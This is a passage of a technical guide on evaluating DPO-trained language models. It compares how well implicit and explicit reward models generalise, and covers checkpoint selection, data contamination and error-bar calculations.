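| Substance against style | RM-Bench | about 1,300 prompts, nine pairs each | 50% | correctness when length and formatting vary |
| Users' differing preferences | RMGAP | 13,164 prompts, four answers each | 50% on pairs, 25% on best of four | response to the style the user needs |
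| Questions about images | VL-RewardBench | 1,247 pairs | 50%, but filtered against small judges | hallucination, reasoning and general quality |
| Questions about images | Multimodal RewardBench | 5,211 pairs | 50% | six domains, including knowledge and safety |

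## How well the implicit reward ranks unfamiliar answers

An implicit reward often has to rank answers unlike those in its training pairs, because another model wrote them or because they concern a different subject. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tested whether it does this as well as an explicit reward model. They trained both kinds on the same preference pairs from Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, starting from instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They then measured accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five others: the other two training datasets, Nectar (general chat), WebGPT (question answering) and a set of human-rated summaries.

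The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three random seeds.

| Model | Training data | Same dataset, implicit | Same dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Arena | 74.6 | 75.3 | 59.2 | 62.2 |
| Gemma 2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemma 7B | Arena | 81.2 | 79.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
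| Gemma 7B | HH-RLHF | 75.3 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| Gemma 7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9 | 82.5 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Arena | 81.1 | 78.8 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
| Mistral 7B | HH-RLHF | 70.7 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 68.1 |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7 | 81.6 | 66.4 | 69.2 |

Implicit and explicit reward models fitted their training data about equally well, and their average accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset differs by 0.1 points. On the other datasets, the explicit model is more accurate in all nine comparisons, by 2.8 points on average.

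Two further experiments with Gemma 2B each changed one thing. In one, the prompts still came from UltraFeedback but Llama 3 8B wrote new answers. In the other, the models trained on summaries of Reddit posts and then ranked summaries of news articles. The explicit model was more accurate in both. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average across all five settings, and 7% at worst.

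The size of the gap is uncertain. For Gemma 2B, the table implies an average gap of 3.7 points on other datasets, but the paper's separate results for each dataset average 2.1. The gap in those results also varies with the training data. After training on Arena data, the implicit reward was about 1 point better than the explicit model on UltraFeedback and Nectar. After training on HH-RLHF, it was about 5 points worse on Nectar and Arena.

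A few points of accuracy can matter when a reward labels new training data. Lin and colleagues ran two more rounds of DPO on Gemma 2B, in which the model wrote eight answers to each prompt and a reward picked the best and the worst. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 11.1% with the implicit reward, and to 13.9% with an explicit reward model trained on the same original pairs.

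### Why the exact tokens might matter

Razin and colleagues trace the gap to how each kind of reward changes during training. An explicit model reads the prompt and the answer, summarises them in a hidden vector $h$, and outputs the inner product of $h$ with a learned vector $u$. A training step on one pair adds a multiple of $h_w-h_l$ to $u$, where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the hidden vectors of the chosen and rejected answers. The reward of any other answer $\bar y$, with hidden vector $\bar h$, then changes by

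$$\Delta r(\bar y)=\eta\,g\,\langle\bar h,\;h_w-h_l\rangle.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the pair's gradient weight. The words of $\bar y$ matter only through its hidden vector. Hidden vectors capture much of a text's meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen answer should usually gain reward too.

The implicit reward is built from token probabilities, which can change even for words outside the training pair. Suppose a user asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 40%, "sure" 30%, "no" 20% and "nope" 10%. The training pair prefers "yes" to "no". If training changes only the tokens' own vectors and not the context vector, the training step raises the score of "yes", lowers that of "no" and leaves the scores of "sure" and "nope" unchanged. But probabilities must sum to one, and because "yes" started out more likely than "no",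 its probability rises by more than that of "no" falls, so the probabilities of "sure" and "nope" fall slightly.

In this example, the first coordinate of each hidden vector in the explicit model measures agreement and the second measures informality. "Yes" is at (1, 0), "no" at (−1, 0), "sure" at (0.8, 0.5) and "nope" at (−0.7, 0.6). The table shows the changes in reward after one small step. Its two columns use different units, so only the signs and the order are comparable.

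| Answer | In the training pair? | Implicit reward | Explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | chosen | +0.8 | +2.0 |
| "no" | rejected | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| "sure" | no | −0.2 | +1.6 |
| "nope" | no | −0.2 | −1.4 |

The explicit reward model has learned to score agreement above disagreement. The implicit reward now ranks "yes" above "no", but it has fallen slightly for "sure" and still doesn't distinguish "sure" from "nope".

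For longer answers, the change in implicit reward is a sum over every token of the unseen answer paired with every token of the two training answers:

$$\Delta\hat r(\bar y)\approx\eta\,g\,\beta^2\sum_k\Big[\sum_s\rho_{k,s}(y_w)\,\langle\bar h_k,h^w_s\rangle-\sum_s\rho_{k,s}(y_l)\,\langle\bar h_k,h^l_s\rangle\Big].$$

Each $h$ is now the hidden vector from which the model predicts one particular token. The explicit formula has nothing like the coefficient $\rho$. For a token $\bar a$ in the unseen answer and a token $a$ in a training answer, it is

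$$\rho=\mathbb{1}[\bar a=a]-p(\bar a)-\bar p(a)+\sum_v\bar p(v)\,p(v),$$

where $\bar p$ and $p$ are the model's next-token probabilities at the two positions. When the tokens are the same, $\rho$ is positive and the reward spreads as it does in an explicit model. When they differ, $\rho$ can be negative, and it tends to be so when each token would have been a likely choice in the other's place. Synonyms fit that description well. For "sure" against "yes", $\rho$ is −0.3 − 0.4 + 0.3 = −0.4. Against "no" it is −0.2, and the difference between the two gives the −0.2 in the table.

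Razin and colleagues turn the one-word case into a theorem, which rests on three main assumptions:

- Training changes only the last layer, meaning $u$ in the explicit model and the token vectors in the implicit one. The hidden vectors stay fixed.
- Every training answer is a single token.
- Both kinds of model are able to rank all the training pairs correctly.

With a small enough learning rate, both then learn the training pairs perfectly. On test pairs made of single tokens that never appeared in a training answer, the implicit reward's accuracy stays at exactly 50%, regardless of the length of training or the hidden vectors, because every pair is a tie, as with "sure" and "nope".

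The theorem guarantees only that the explicit model will eventually rank correctly every test pair that one particular vector ranks correctly. That vector is the shortest one that scores every chosen training answer at least 1 above the rejected answer paired with it. If the hidden vectors don't separate good answers from bad ones, the guarantee could cover very few test pairs.

Real answers share many tokens with one another, and real training changes the hidden vectors, so an implicit reward isn't normally limited to chance accuracy. The theorem also covers only new answers, not new prompts. Razin and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Im and Li that, under similar conditions, implicit rewards can generalise well to new prompts when the answers stay the same. This fits the RMGAP results of Zhou and Li, in which rephrasing only the prompts affected DPO models no more than it affected the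 leading explicit model.

### Agreeing in different words

To test the prediction on whole sentences, Razin and colleagues used 120 prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, 80 for training and 40 for testing. They wrote four agreeing answers, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four disagreeing ones, such as "My judgement: never", and always labelled the agreeing answer as chosen. They trained both kinds of reward on four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, this time updating all the weights. They then replaced the answers with paraphrases, such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope".

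| Answers | Prompts | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | training | 100% | 100% |
| Original | new | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased | new | 100% | 1.9% |

A score of 2% is much worse than guessing. The implicit reward put the paraphrases in the wrong order almost every time, which goes beyond the ties in the theorem. The choice of sentences may explain this. The test had only four distinct pairs of answers, made from two agreeing and two disagreeing paraphrases. Both agreeing paraphrases begin with "My", as do two of the four rejected training answers and none of the chosen ones. A reward that had learned to give lower scores to answers beginning with "My" would get all four pairs wrong. It would still be relying on surface tokens, but other paraphrases might have given a score closer to 50%.

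### Paraphrases, translations and new domains

Razin and colleagues' larger experiment used ordinary preference data and six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained both kinds of reward on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs and tested them on 200 others. They also tested them on versions of those 200 pairs that GPT-4.1 had reworded, keeping as little of the original wording as possible, or translated into French and Spanish. Further tests covered two new domains, mathematics and programming. They then trained on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of right and wrong mathematics solutions, which made mathematics the familiar domain and chat a new one.

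The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the six models and three seeds.

| Test pairs | Trained on UltraFeedback: explicit | Implicit | Trained on RewardMATH: explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
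| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench, programming | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After training on chat, the implicit reward is less accurate than the explicit model on every version of the chat pairs, but matches or beats it on mathematics and programming. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards generalise worse to new wording and comparably or better to new domains.

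The first half of that conclusion needs qualifying, because the implicit reward was already 10.6 points less accurate on the unaltered pairs. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of each kind of reward by between 6 and 7 points, so the gap barely changed. Translation lowered the explicit model's accuracy by about 10 points and the implicit reward's by only about 3, though the implicit reward remained less accurate. Measured against chance, paraphrasing did hurt the implicit reward more, since it lost nearly half of its lead over 50% and the explicit model lost about a quarter. Razin and colleagues argue that changes in wording also explain the gap on unaltered pairs, because new answers to similar prompts are worded differently.

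The mathematics results are stronger evidence. After training on RewardMATH, the two kinds of reward were equally accurate on held-out pairs, but on RewardBench's mathematics pairs the explicit model scored 98.8% and the implicit one 51.5%. The implicit reward did worse there after training on mathematics than after training on chat, so it had probably learned something specific to the wording of RewardMATH's solutions. But the two datasets may differ in more than wording, because the chosen answers in RewardBench's mathematics pairs are human reference solutions.

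The token account doesn't explain why implicit rewards should be better in new domains, and Razin and colleagues don't answer that question. In programming, sensitivity to single tokens may be an advantage, because RewardBench's correct and buggy programs often differ by only a token or two. The advantage in new domains may also help explain why implicit rewards did better in the comparison on RM-Bench, since the models there were trained largely on conversational data and the benchmark includes mathematics and programming.

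Each test set has at most 200 pairs, so the gap of 2.9 points in French could be chance. Averaging over six models doesn't remove this sampling error because every model ranked the same pairs. The small training sets may also have widened the gap on familiar data. Lin and colleagues trained on far more UltraFeedback pairs and found a difference of less than 3 points on held-out ones, though they used different models and settings.

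Explicit models are often sensitive to rewording. *Reward Auditor* measures how much confidence a reward model loses when the answers in RM-Bench's chat pairs change form. Confidence is the Bradley-Terry probability that the chosen answer wins. Of 21 explicit models, 17 lost a statistically significant amount when synonyms replaced key words, and 18 did when the answers were in another language. Of the two DPO models, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct lost confidence in both tests and Tulu-2-DPO-13B lost none in either. These results don't refute the token account, because the released models differ in training data and size, and a model that starts with low confidence has little to lose. But they do mean that an evaluator can't infer a model's robustness from whether its reward is explicit or implicit.

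### Is the real problem that generation is hard?

Another explanation is that a DPO model's reward is also its policy. If writing a good answer is harder than recognising one, learning a reward in the form of a policy should take more data.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, give the most developed version of this argument. They note that an explicit reward model can't contain any information about people's preferences that was not in its training pairs. They also prove that, if policies and reward models can express the same set of rewards, DPO and RLHF should reach the same policy under ideal conditions. In their experiments, they used DPO to train Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, and trained an explicit reward model on the same preference pairs. A further round of DPO on fresh samples ranked by that reward model still improved the policy.

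They argue that the rule for judging a summary is simpler than the optimal policy under that rule, and that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler rules. An explicit reward model scores the finished answer once. A policy generates each token before the later ones exist, so an optimal policy's probabilities must reflect how good all the possible continuations are. DPO trains a policy to produce those probabilities directly.

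Several experiments support this. On held-out pairs, the explicit reward model was the most accurate, followed by a reward computed from the policy's log-probabilities alone, and then by DPO's implicit reward. Best-of-N selection gave the same order when N was large enough. Explicit models much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as those the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is a fairly simple task.

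Swamy and colleagues also devised two tasks in which writing should be no harder than judging. In one, the summaries are only two words long, so there is almost nothing to plan. In the other, summaries are scored by how many words they share, in order, with a human-written reference. A model can judge by that rule only if it has learned the reference, in which case it could also write the reference out. The extra round with an explicit model raised the win rate by at most about 1 point on two-word summaries and not at all on the word-matching task.

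This is good evidence about policies, but the last two tests measured the quality of generated summaries, not the ranking accuracy of an implicit reward. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generation may explain why DPO's policies do worse than RLHF's. They deny that it explains the difference in ranking accuracy, citing their Hamiltonian-cycle experiment, where an implicit reward ranked answers almost perfectly although its policy never produced a correct one.

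Their results on mathematics point the same way. The two kinds of reward tied at 97% on held-out RewardMATH pairs, and after training on chat the implicit reward was 22 points ahead on RewardBench's mathematics pairs. If the implicit reward ranked answers less accurately because writing is harder than judging, it should have trailed most in mathematics, where solving a problem is usually harder than checking a solution. It trailed furthest on familiar data in general chat, where that difference in difficulty is much less obvious.

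*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 workshop paper, combines the two explanations. It also argues that generating good answers is harder than telling good from bad, and adds that fitting the DPO objective requires a larger model. Limited capacity is unlikely to be the full explanation, because both of Razin and colleagues' rewards ranked over 99% of their training pairs correctly and still differed on new ones. The workshop paper's other argument, which is closer to the token account, is that a method that adjusts token probabilities learns slowly about most tokens, because vocabularies are large and most tokens are rare.

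The study proposes removing the log-softmax, the step that turns token scores into log-probabilities. In the one-word example, this would stop "sure" from losing reward when "yes" gains it, but it would not separate "sure" from "nope", because neither score would move.

Razin and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to rule out two simpler causes of the gap. The first was that an implicit reward depends on hidden vectors from the middle of an answer, which may not reflect what the whole answer means. An explicit model that averaged the hidden vectors of all the tokens still behaved much like an ordinary explicit model. The second was the reference model, but training an implicit reward without one didn't close the gap.

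They also tested a reward model that is given the question and the answer and asked whether the answer is correct. Its reward is the probability of "Yes". It scored 71.4% on UltraFeedback and 66.7% on the paraphrased pairs, closer to the explicit model than to the implicit one on both. This reward is also a token probability, but the token is always the same, so the reward doesn't depend directly on the answer's wording.

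For ranking accuracy, dependence on tokens is the better supported of the two explanations because it has a specific mechanism and correctly predicted the failure on paraphrases. The main gap is that nobody has shown how much of the difference it accounts for in a model trained on a full-sized dataset.

### Testing a DPO model on altered answers

An evaluator can run the same kind of test on any DPO model with its reference model and some held-out preference pairs:

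1. Measure reward accuracy on the original pairs.
2. Have a language model paraphrase both answers in every pair, with instructions to keep the meaning and share as few words as possible with the original.
3. Translate both answers into one or two languages that the model supports.
4. Add labelled pairs from a domain missing from the training data.
5. Score every version with the same reference model and report each accuracy separately.

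Accuracy needs to be reported separately for each test set. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the explicit and implicit rewards trained on UltraFeedback average 65.8% and 65.9% respectively over seven test sets. These averages make the two look interchangeable, but one is 11 points better on paraphrased chat and the other is 22 points better on a set of mathematics problems.

Altering the answers makes some pairs unusable. Razin and colleagues removed prompts that ask for a translation, because these make no sense once the answers are in another language. Paraphrasing can also spoil an answer that has to contain a particular name. They checked 40 paraphrases by hand and found one failure, which was of this kind. A second language model flagged 9 of all 400 paraphrases.

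When one language model paraphrases both answers, it may bring them closer in quality if the chosen answer was better partly because it was better written. Some loss of accuracy is then legitimate. An explicit reward model trained on the same pairs is a useful control because it can be tested on the same paraphrases. Without one, the evaluator can have people relabel a sample of the paraphrased pairs to see how often the original preference still holds.

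Each altered pair has an original, so the paired error formula applies. Suppose that paraphrasing 1,000 pairs turns 170 correct rankings into wrong ones and 90 wrong rankings into correct ones. Accuracy falls by 8 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The 260 changed rankings are also worth reporting, because paraphrasing could change the rankings of a quarter of all pairs without lowering overall accuracy. The new-domain pairs have no originals, so their accuracy needs its own confidence interval, and a low score may only mean that the pairs are harder.

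*Reward Auditor* compares confidence instead of accuracy, which can reveal a drop in confidence before any ranking flips. For each pair, it subtracts the confidence on the altered version from the confidence on the original. The effect size is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. To test whether chance could explain the effect, the method flips the sign of each difference at random, recomputes the test statistic, and repeats this many times. The p-value is roughly the share of these trials in which the statistic is at least as large as the real one. An evaluator who tests many kinds of alteration should correct for the number of tests, as *Reward Auditor* does, because otherwise one in twenty harmless alterations would, on average, look significant at the usual 5% level.

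## How to run both evaluations and read them together

How much weight to give each evaluation depends on how the model will be used. If it will only answer users, developers should choose between checkpoints by generation quality and use ranking accuracy to work out what went wrong. If they will also use its implicit reward after training, for example to label new pairs, the reward must also accurately rank the kind of answers it will be used on.

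### Answering users

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give a good reason not to choose a chat model by its ranking score. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses, including IPO, with seven values of $\beta$ for each loss. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human ones. For DPO, reward accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Among IPO models of the same size, higher accuracy did not come with a higher win rate. Training loss predicted win rate no better than reward accuracy did.

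### Labelling new preference pairs

In Chen and colleagues' bootstrapping experiment, Zephyr started with a length-corrected win rate of 12.7% on AlpacaEval 2. Two rounds of training on pairs that the implicit reward picked from 16 samples per prompt raised it to 20.7%. Two rounds on the original pairs lowered it to 5.0%, and prompting the model to grade its own answers raised it only to 14.1%.

The gain depended on the length penalty. When the implicit reward labelled all the training pairs, one round reached 18.9% with the penalty and 13.3% without it. Doubling the penalty gave 14.4%. Chen and colleagues saw no further improvement after three rounds.

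The implicit reward's labels agreed with GPT-4o's on 69.8% of 500 pairs of the model's own answers. An explicit reward model trained on the same preference data agreed on 62.4%, and another explicit model trained on 555,000 pairs agreed on 65.6%. The implicit reward's lead of 7.4 points over the first explicit model is larger than sampling error. But the 500 pairs came from the new training set, so the implicit reward had already picked their answers as the best and worst of 16. A reward is usually more accurate on pairs with large margins, and only the implicit reward gave these pairs large margins.

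In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) trained an implicit and an explicit reward model from the same Pythia checkpoint on the same preference pairs. They then sampled 2 to 16 answers to each prompt and used each model to pick the best and the worst. The explicit model was more accurate in every setting. Another explicit model, built on Mistral 7B, defined the correct choices, which may have biased the result in the explicit model's favour. Still, the result agrees with the higher win rates that Lin and colleagues obtained with explicit labels, so a developer who has the original preference pairs should normally train an explicit model and test it as a labeller.

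Bad labels can reverse the advantage of using an explicit reward model. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with clean labels, three rounds of DPO labelled by the explicit model reached an average win rate of 72.7%, against 63.3% for ordinary DPO. With 30% of the original labels flipped, the rates were 54.4% and 49.1%. With 45% flipped, the three-round method fell to 11.3%, below ordinary DPO's 37.6%, because each new round trained the policy on the explicit model's mistakes.

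Zhang and colleagues also mixed an explicit model's predicted preference probabilities into the labels of the original pairs and ran DPO once, without sampling new answers. This reached 68.0% in 1.55 hours of training, compared with 2.67 hours for the three rounds. Probabilities from an implicit reward worked less well.

### Selecting training data

An implicit reward can also be used to choose which existing pairs to train on. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) scored four preference datasets with a Llama 3 DPO model and kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest reward margins. They then trained a different model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on each selection. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

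| Dataset | Smallest margins, 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

Training on the selected data beat training on a random tenth on all four datasets, but only by about 1 point, and any one of these gains could be due to chance. Qi and colleagues also trained explicit reward models on the same selections. These models beat those trained on a random tenth, but did worse than those trained on the full dataset in three of the four cases.

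The method ranks pairs by signed margin, so it first selects those that the implicit reward ranks against their labels. If the reward ranks more than 10% of pairs against their labels, every selected pair is one of them. Some will be hard pairs worth learning from and others will be labelling errors. Qi and colleagues justify the method by the size of the gradient, but their argument assumes that margins are not negative. Anyone using the method should therefore have people relabel a sample of the selected pairs. A more accurate reward doesn't remove the problem, because it also ranks more of the mislabelled pairs against their labels.

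### Reranking samples and rewarding single tokens

Because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens, developers can split it into a score for each token or reasoning step. Reinforcement learning can then reward the useful parts of a solution instead of only its final answer. But DPO trains only the total. A correct solution with a total of 6 might have step scores of 2, 2 and 2, or of 9, −4 and 1. The DPO loss is the same for both, but with the second set, reinforcement learning would discourage the second step, which may have been correct.

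Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, train the partial sums directly. For the first $t$ tokens of an answer, they define a prefix value

$$\bar v_t=\frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}.$$

At every token, training pushes this value above a positive margin if the answer is correct and below the corresponding negative margin if it is wrong. The table compares the resulting reward with a DPO reward in three uses. The first is best-of-N selection on two mathematics tests, averaged over N = 4, 16 and 64. The second is finding faulty steps in the written solutions of ProcessBench, scored by F1, which balances missed errors against false alarms. The third is reinforcement learning with the reward's token scores added to a check of the final answer, measured by the trained policy's accuracy. The last column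 shows the accuracy after the same training with only that check.

| Model | Reward | Best-of-N | Faulty steps (F1) | After RL | RL, answer check only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | DPO | 26.3 | 27.8 | 14.0 | 14.5 |
| | prefix value | 28.1 | 39.1 | 16.3 | |
| Qwen3-8B | DPO | 46.7 | 42.4 | 34.3 | 33.5 |
| | prefix value | 46.8 | 45.6 | 36.3 | |
| Llama 3.2 1B | DPO | 7.7 | 27.5 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
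| | prefix value | 8.6 | 34.0 | 4.7 | |
| Llama 3.2 3B | DPO | 19.9 | 31.9 | 8.8 | 9.8 |
| | prefix value | 20.7 | 38.3 | 9.9 | |

The DPO reward selects whole answers nearly as well as the prefix-value reward but is clearly worse at finding faulty steps. Its token scores helped two policies and hurt the other two. A good best-of-N result is therefore weak evidence that the token scores are sound, and anyone who plans to use them needs to test them on labelled steps.

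The two uses also seem to favour different training. On Qwen3-0.6B, giving more weight to late tokens improved best-of-N selection on one of the tests, MATH-500, from 45.2% to 46.5%, but lowered the F1 score for faulty steps from 39.1 to 37.2. Giving more weight to early tokens did the opposite. Token scores can also change a lot during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) reports that the tokens with the largest implicit rewards at earlier checkpoints have only limited overlap with those at the final checkpoint.

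### What to log at each checkpoint

Hugging Face's DPO trainer records reward accuracy, the average reward margin, and the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected answers. Its standard log doesn't include KL divergence, answer length or win rate, because these require the model to generate text. The developer has to measure them separately, using the same prompts at every checkpoint.

| Quantity | Measured on | Warning sign |
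|---|---|---|
| Reward accuracy | held-out pairs | it keeps rising while the win rate falls |
| Log-probabilities of chosen and rejected answers | the same pairs | both fall steeply |
| KL divergence from the reference model | sampled answers | it grows without a gain in win rate |
| Answer length | sampled answers | the raw win rate rises but the length-corrected one does not |
| Win rate | fixed prompts | it drops below that of an earlier checkpoint |

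The KL divergence can be estimated by sampling one answer per prompt from the policy, averaging the implicit rewards and dividing by $\beta$. The samples must come from the unmodified distribution, at temperature 1 and without top-p, so answers generated for the win rate under other settings can't be reused. Win rates should be measured with the settings that users will get. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under test and can even increase the variance.

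Developers should evaluate several times within the first epoch. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation runs, most models trained with a low $\beta$ reached their best win rate within the first quarter of an epoch, then got worse as the KL divergence grew. Across runs, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased, roughly following $d(a-b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Plotting win rate against $d$ quickly shows whether a run has passed its peak.

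A falling log-probability for the chosen answers isn't enough reason to stop training. When the reference model has learned to imitate the chosen answers, their average log-ratio is approximately $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which can't be positive and falls as the policy moves away from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates first improved as this log-ratio fell, then declined. The fall is harmful if the lost probability goes to worse answers (likelihood displacement). Measuring the win rate or reading samples can reveal this.

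They also regressed the log-ratio on answer length, using answers sampled from the model itself, to measure how much of the variation length alone could explain. Length explained the most for the smallest model and for runs that stayed close to the reference model. This check takes one regression per checkpoint, and a high value means that the implicit reward may mostly measure length.

### Test sets and contamination

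A full evaluation needs separate data for each decision:

- about 1,000 preference pairs from the same source as the training pairs, and a smaller set of altered or unfamiliar ones
- 500 prompts for choosing a checkpoint and another 500 for reporting its win rate
- at least 200 prompts for testing the implicit reward on the model's own samples, if the reward will have a use.

Datasets such as UltraFeedback have several answers to each prompt, so a random split of the pairs can put the same answer in both training and test data. Splitting by prompt avoids this.

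Public benchmarks also need to be checked for overlap with the training data, usually by searching for sequences of words that appear in both. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that matching eight words at a time revealed prompts shared by UltraFeedback and TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that 5,402 prompts in its dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs overlapped with RewardBench, and that a cleaned version still had 445. Reward models retrained on the cleaned data scored higher, so contamination doesn't always inflate a score.

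Word matching misses paraphrases and translations, as *K2-Horizon* (2026) acknowledges. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) therefore also uses embeddings to compare texts by meaning, and has a judge model decide on the closest matches. Word matching can also wrongly match unrelated writing prompts, because they often share stock phrases. For tests such as Arena-Hard, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) removes a training prompt only if it matches a test prompt exactly or shares with it both a word sequence and something specific, such as a title or a name. This removed 27 of 12,999 prompts.

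For a DPO model, the search for leaked data should cover answers as well as prompts, because a leaked pair reveals which answer was preferred. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that leaks may help implicit rewards more than explicit ones, which could make a comparison on contaminated pairs unfair. When they flipped preference labels at random, a DPO model memorised them all, while an explicit reward model with the same backbone and training stayed at chance.

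### An invented example with two checkpoints

Suppose a developer has saved two checkpoints, A and B, from one DPO run. All the numbers here are invented. Checkpoint A has a reward accuracy of 72% on 1,000 held-out pairs, and a judge prefers its answers to those of the SFT model on 55% of 500 prompts. On the same data, checkpoint B has a reward accuracy of 78%, and the judge prefers its answers on 48% of the prompts. The table gives the 95% margins of error in percentage points.

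| | A | B | Difference | Margin, unpaired | Margin, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward accuracy | 72 ± 2.8 | 78 ± 2.6 | B leads by 6 | ± 3.8 | ± 2.7 |
| Win rate | 55 ± 4.4 | 48 ± 4.4 | A leads by 7 | ± 6.2 | ± 4.3 |

The unpaired margin for the win rates comes from the two standard errors, which are both about 2.2 points:

$$1.96\times\sqrt{2.22^2+2.23^2}\approx 6.2.$$

A's lead is therefore between 1 and 13 points. This calculation treats the two checkpoints' results as independent, but both were tested on the same prompts, some of which will be hard for both. A paired test removes this shared difficulty by counting only the prompts on which the results differ. Suppose that A beats the SFT model and B loses to it on 80 prompts, and that the reverse happens on 45. The paired error formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points for the difference, so A's lead is between about 3 and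 11 points. For the ranking test, suppose that A alone is right on 65 pairs and B alone on 125. B's lead is then between about 3 and 9 points.

Miller gives an equivalent formula for when the individual results are no longer available but their correlation $\rho$ is known:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}.$$

With the invented counts, the correlation is about 0.5 in both tests, so pairing cuts the margins of error by nearly 30%. Without pairing, the same reduction would take twice as much data.

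The developer could also have the judge compare A's answers directly with B's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two win rates imply that A would win about 57% of the time. The developer could also reduce noise by sampling several answers per prompt and averaging their scores before computing the error. Miller calculates that four answers per prompt halve the variance if the prompts' difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial.

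These margins are probably still too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Correcting for this would widen the paired margin on the win rate from 4.3 points to between 7 and 11, and A's lead would no longer be clear. Repeating the comparison on the 500 reserved prompts would be worthwhile. With more than two checkpoints, the developer can first test whether any of them differ, using the repeated-measures analysis of variance in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026). For two checkpoints, this analysis gives the same result as a paired t-test.

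On this evidence, the developer should release checkpoint A if the model will only answer users. B's higher reward accuracy doesn't help users, and its answers may be no better than the SFT model's.

B is the better choice for selecting data, as long as the 1,000 test pairs came from the dataset that needs filtering. For labelling new pairs or reranking samples, B is only the first candidate to test, because its 78% accuracy may not carry over to the model's own answers. The developer could also use both checkpoints, with A writing the answers and B ranking them. Neither score helps with token-level rewards, because reward accuracy tests only the total reward for each answer.

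### Testing the reward on the model's own samples

The own-sample test measures whether choosing by implicit reward gives better answers than choosing at random:

1. Sample N answers, say 16, to each held-out prompt. Use the model and decoding settings planned for the real task.
2. Compute the implicit reward of every answer and pick the highest.
3. Score the quality of all the answers by a method independent of the reward, such as checking the final result of a mathematics problem.
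4. For each prompt, subtract the average quality of all N answers from the quality of the picked one.

The average is exactly what a random choice would achieve in the long run, so there is no need to draw one. If $q_{ij}$ is the quality of answer $j$ to prompt $i$, and $j^*$ is the picked answer, the gain over $n$ prompts is

$$G_N=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(q_{ij^*}-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}q_{ij}\Big).$$

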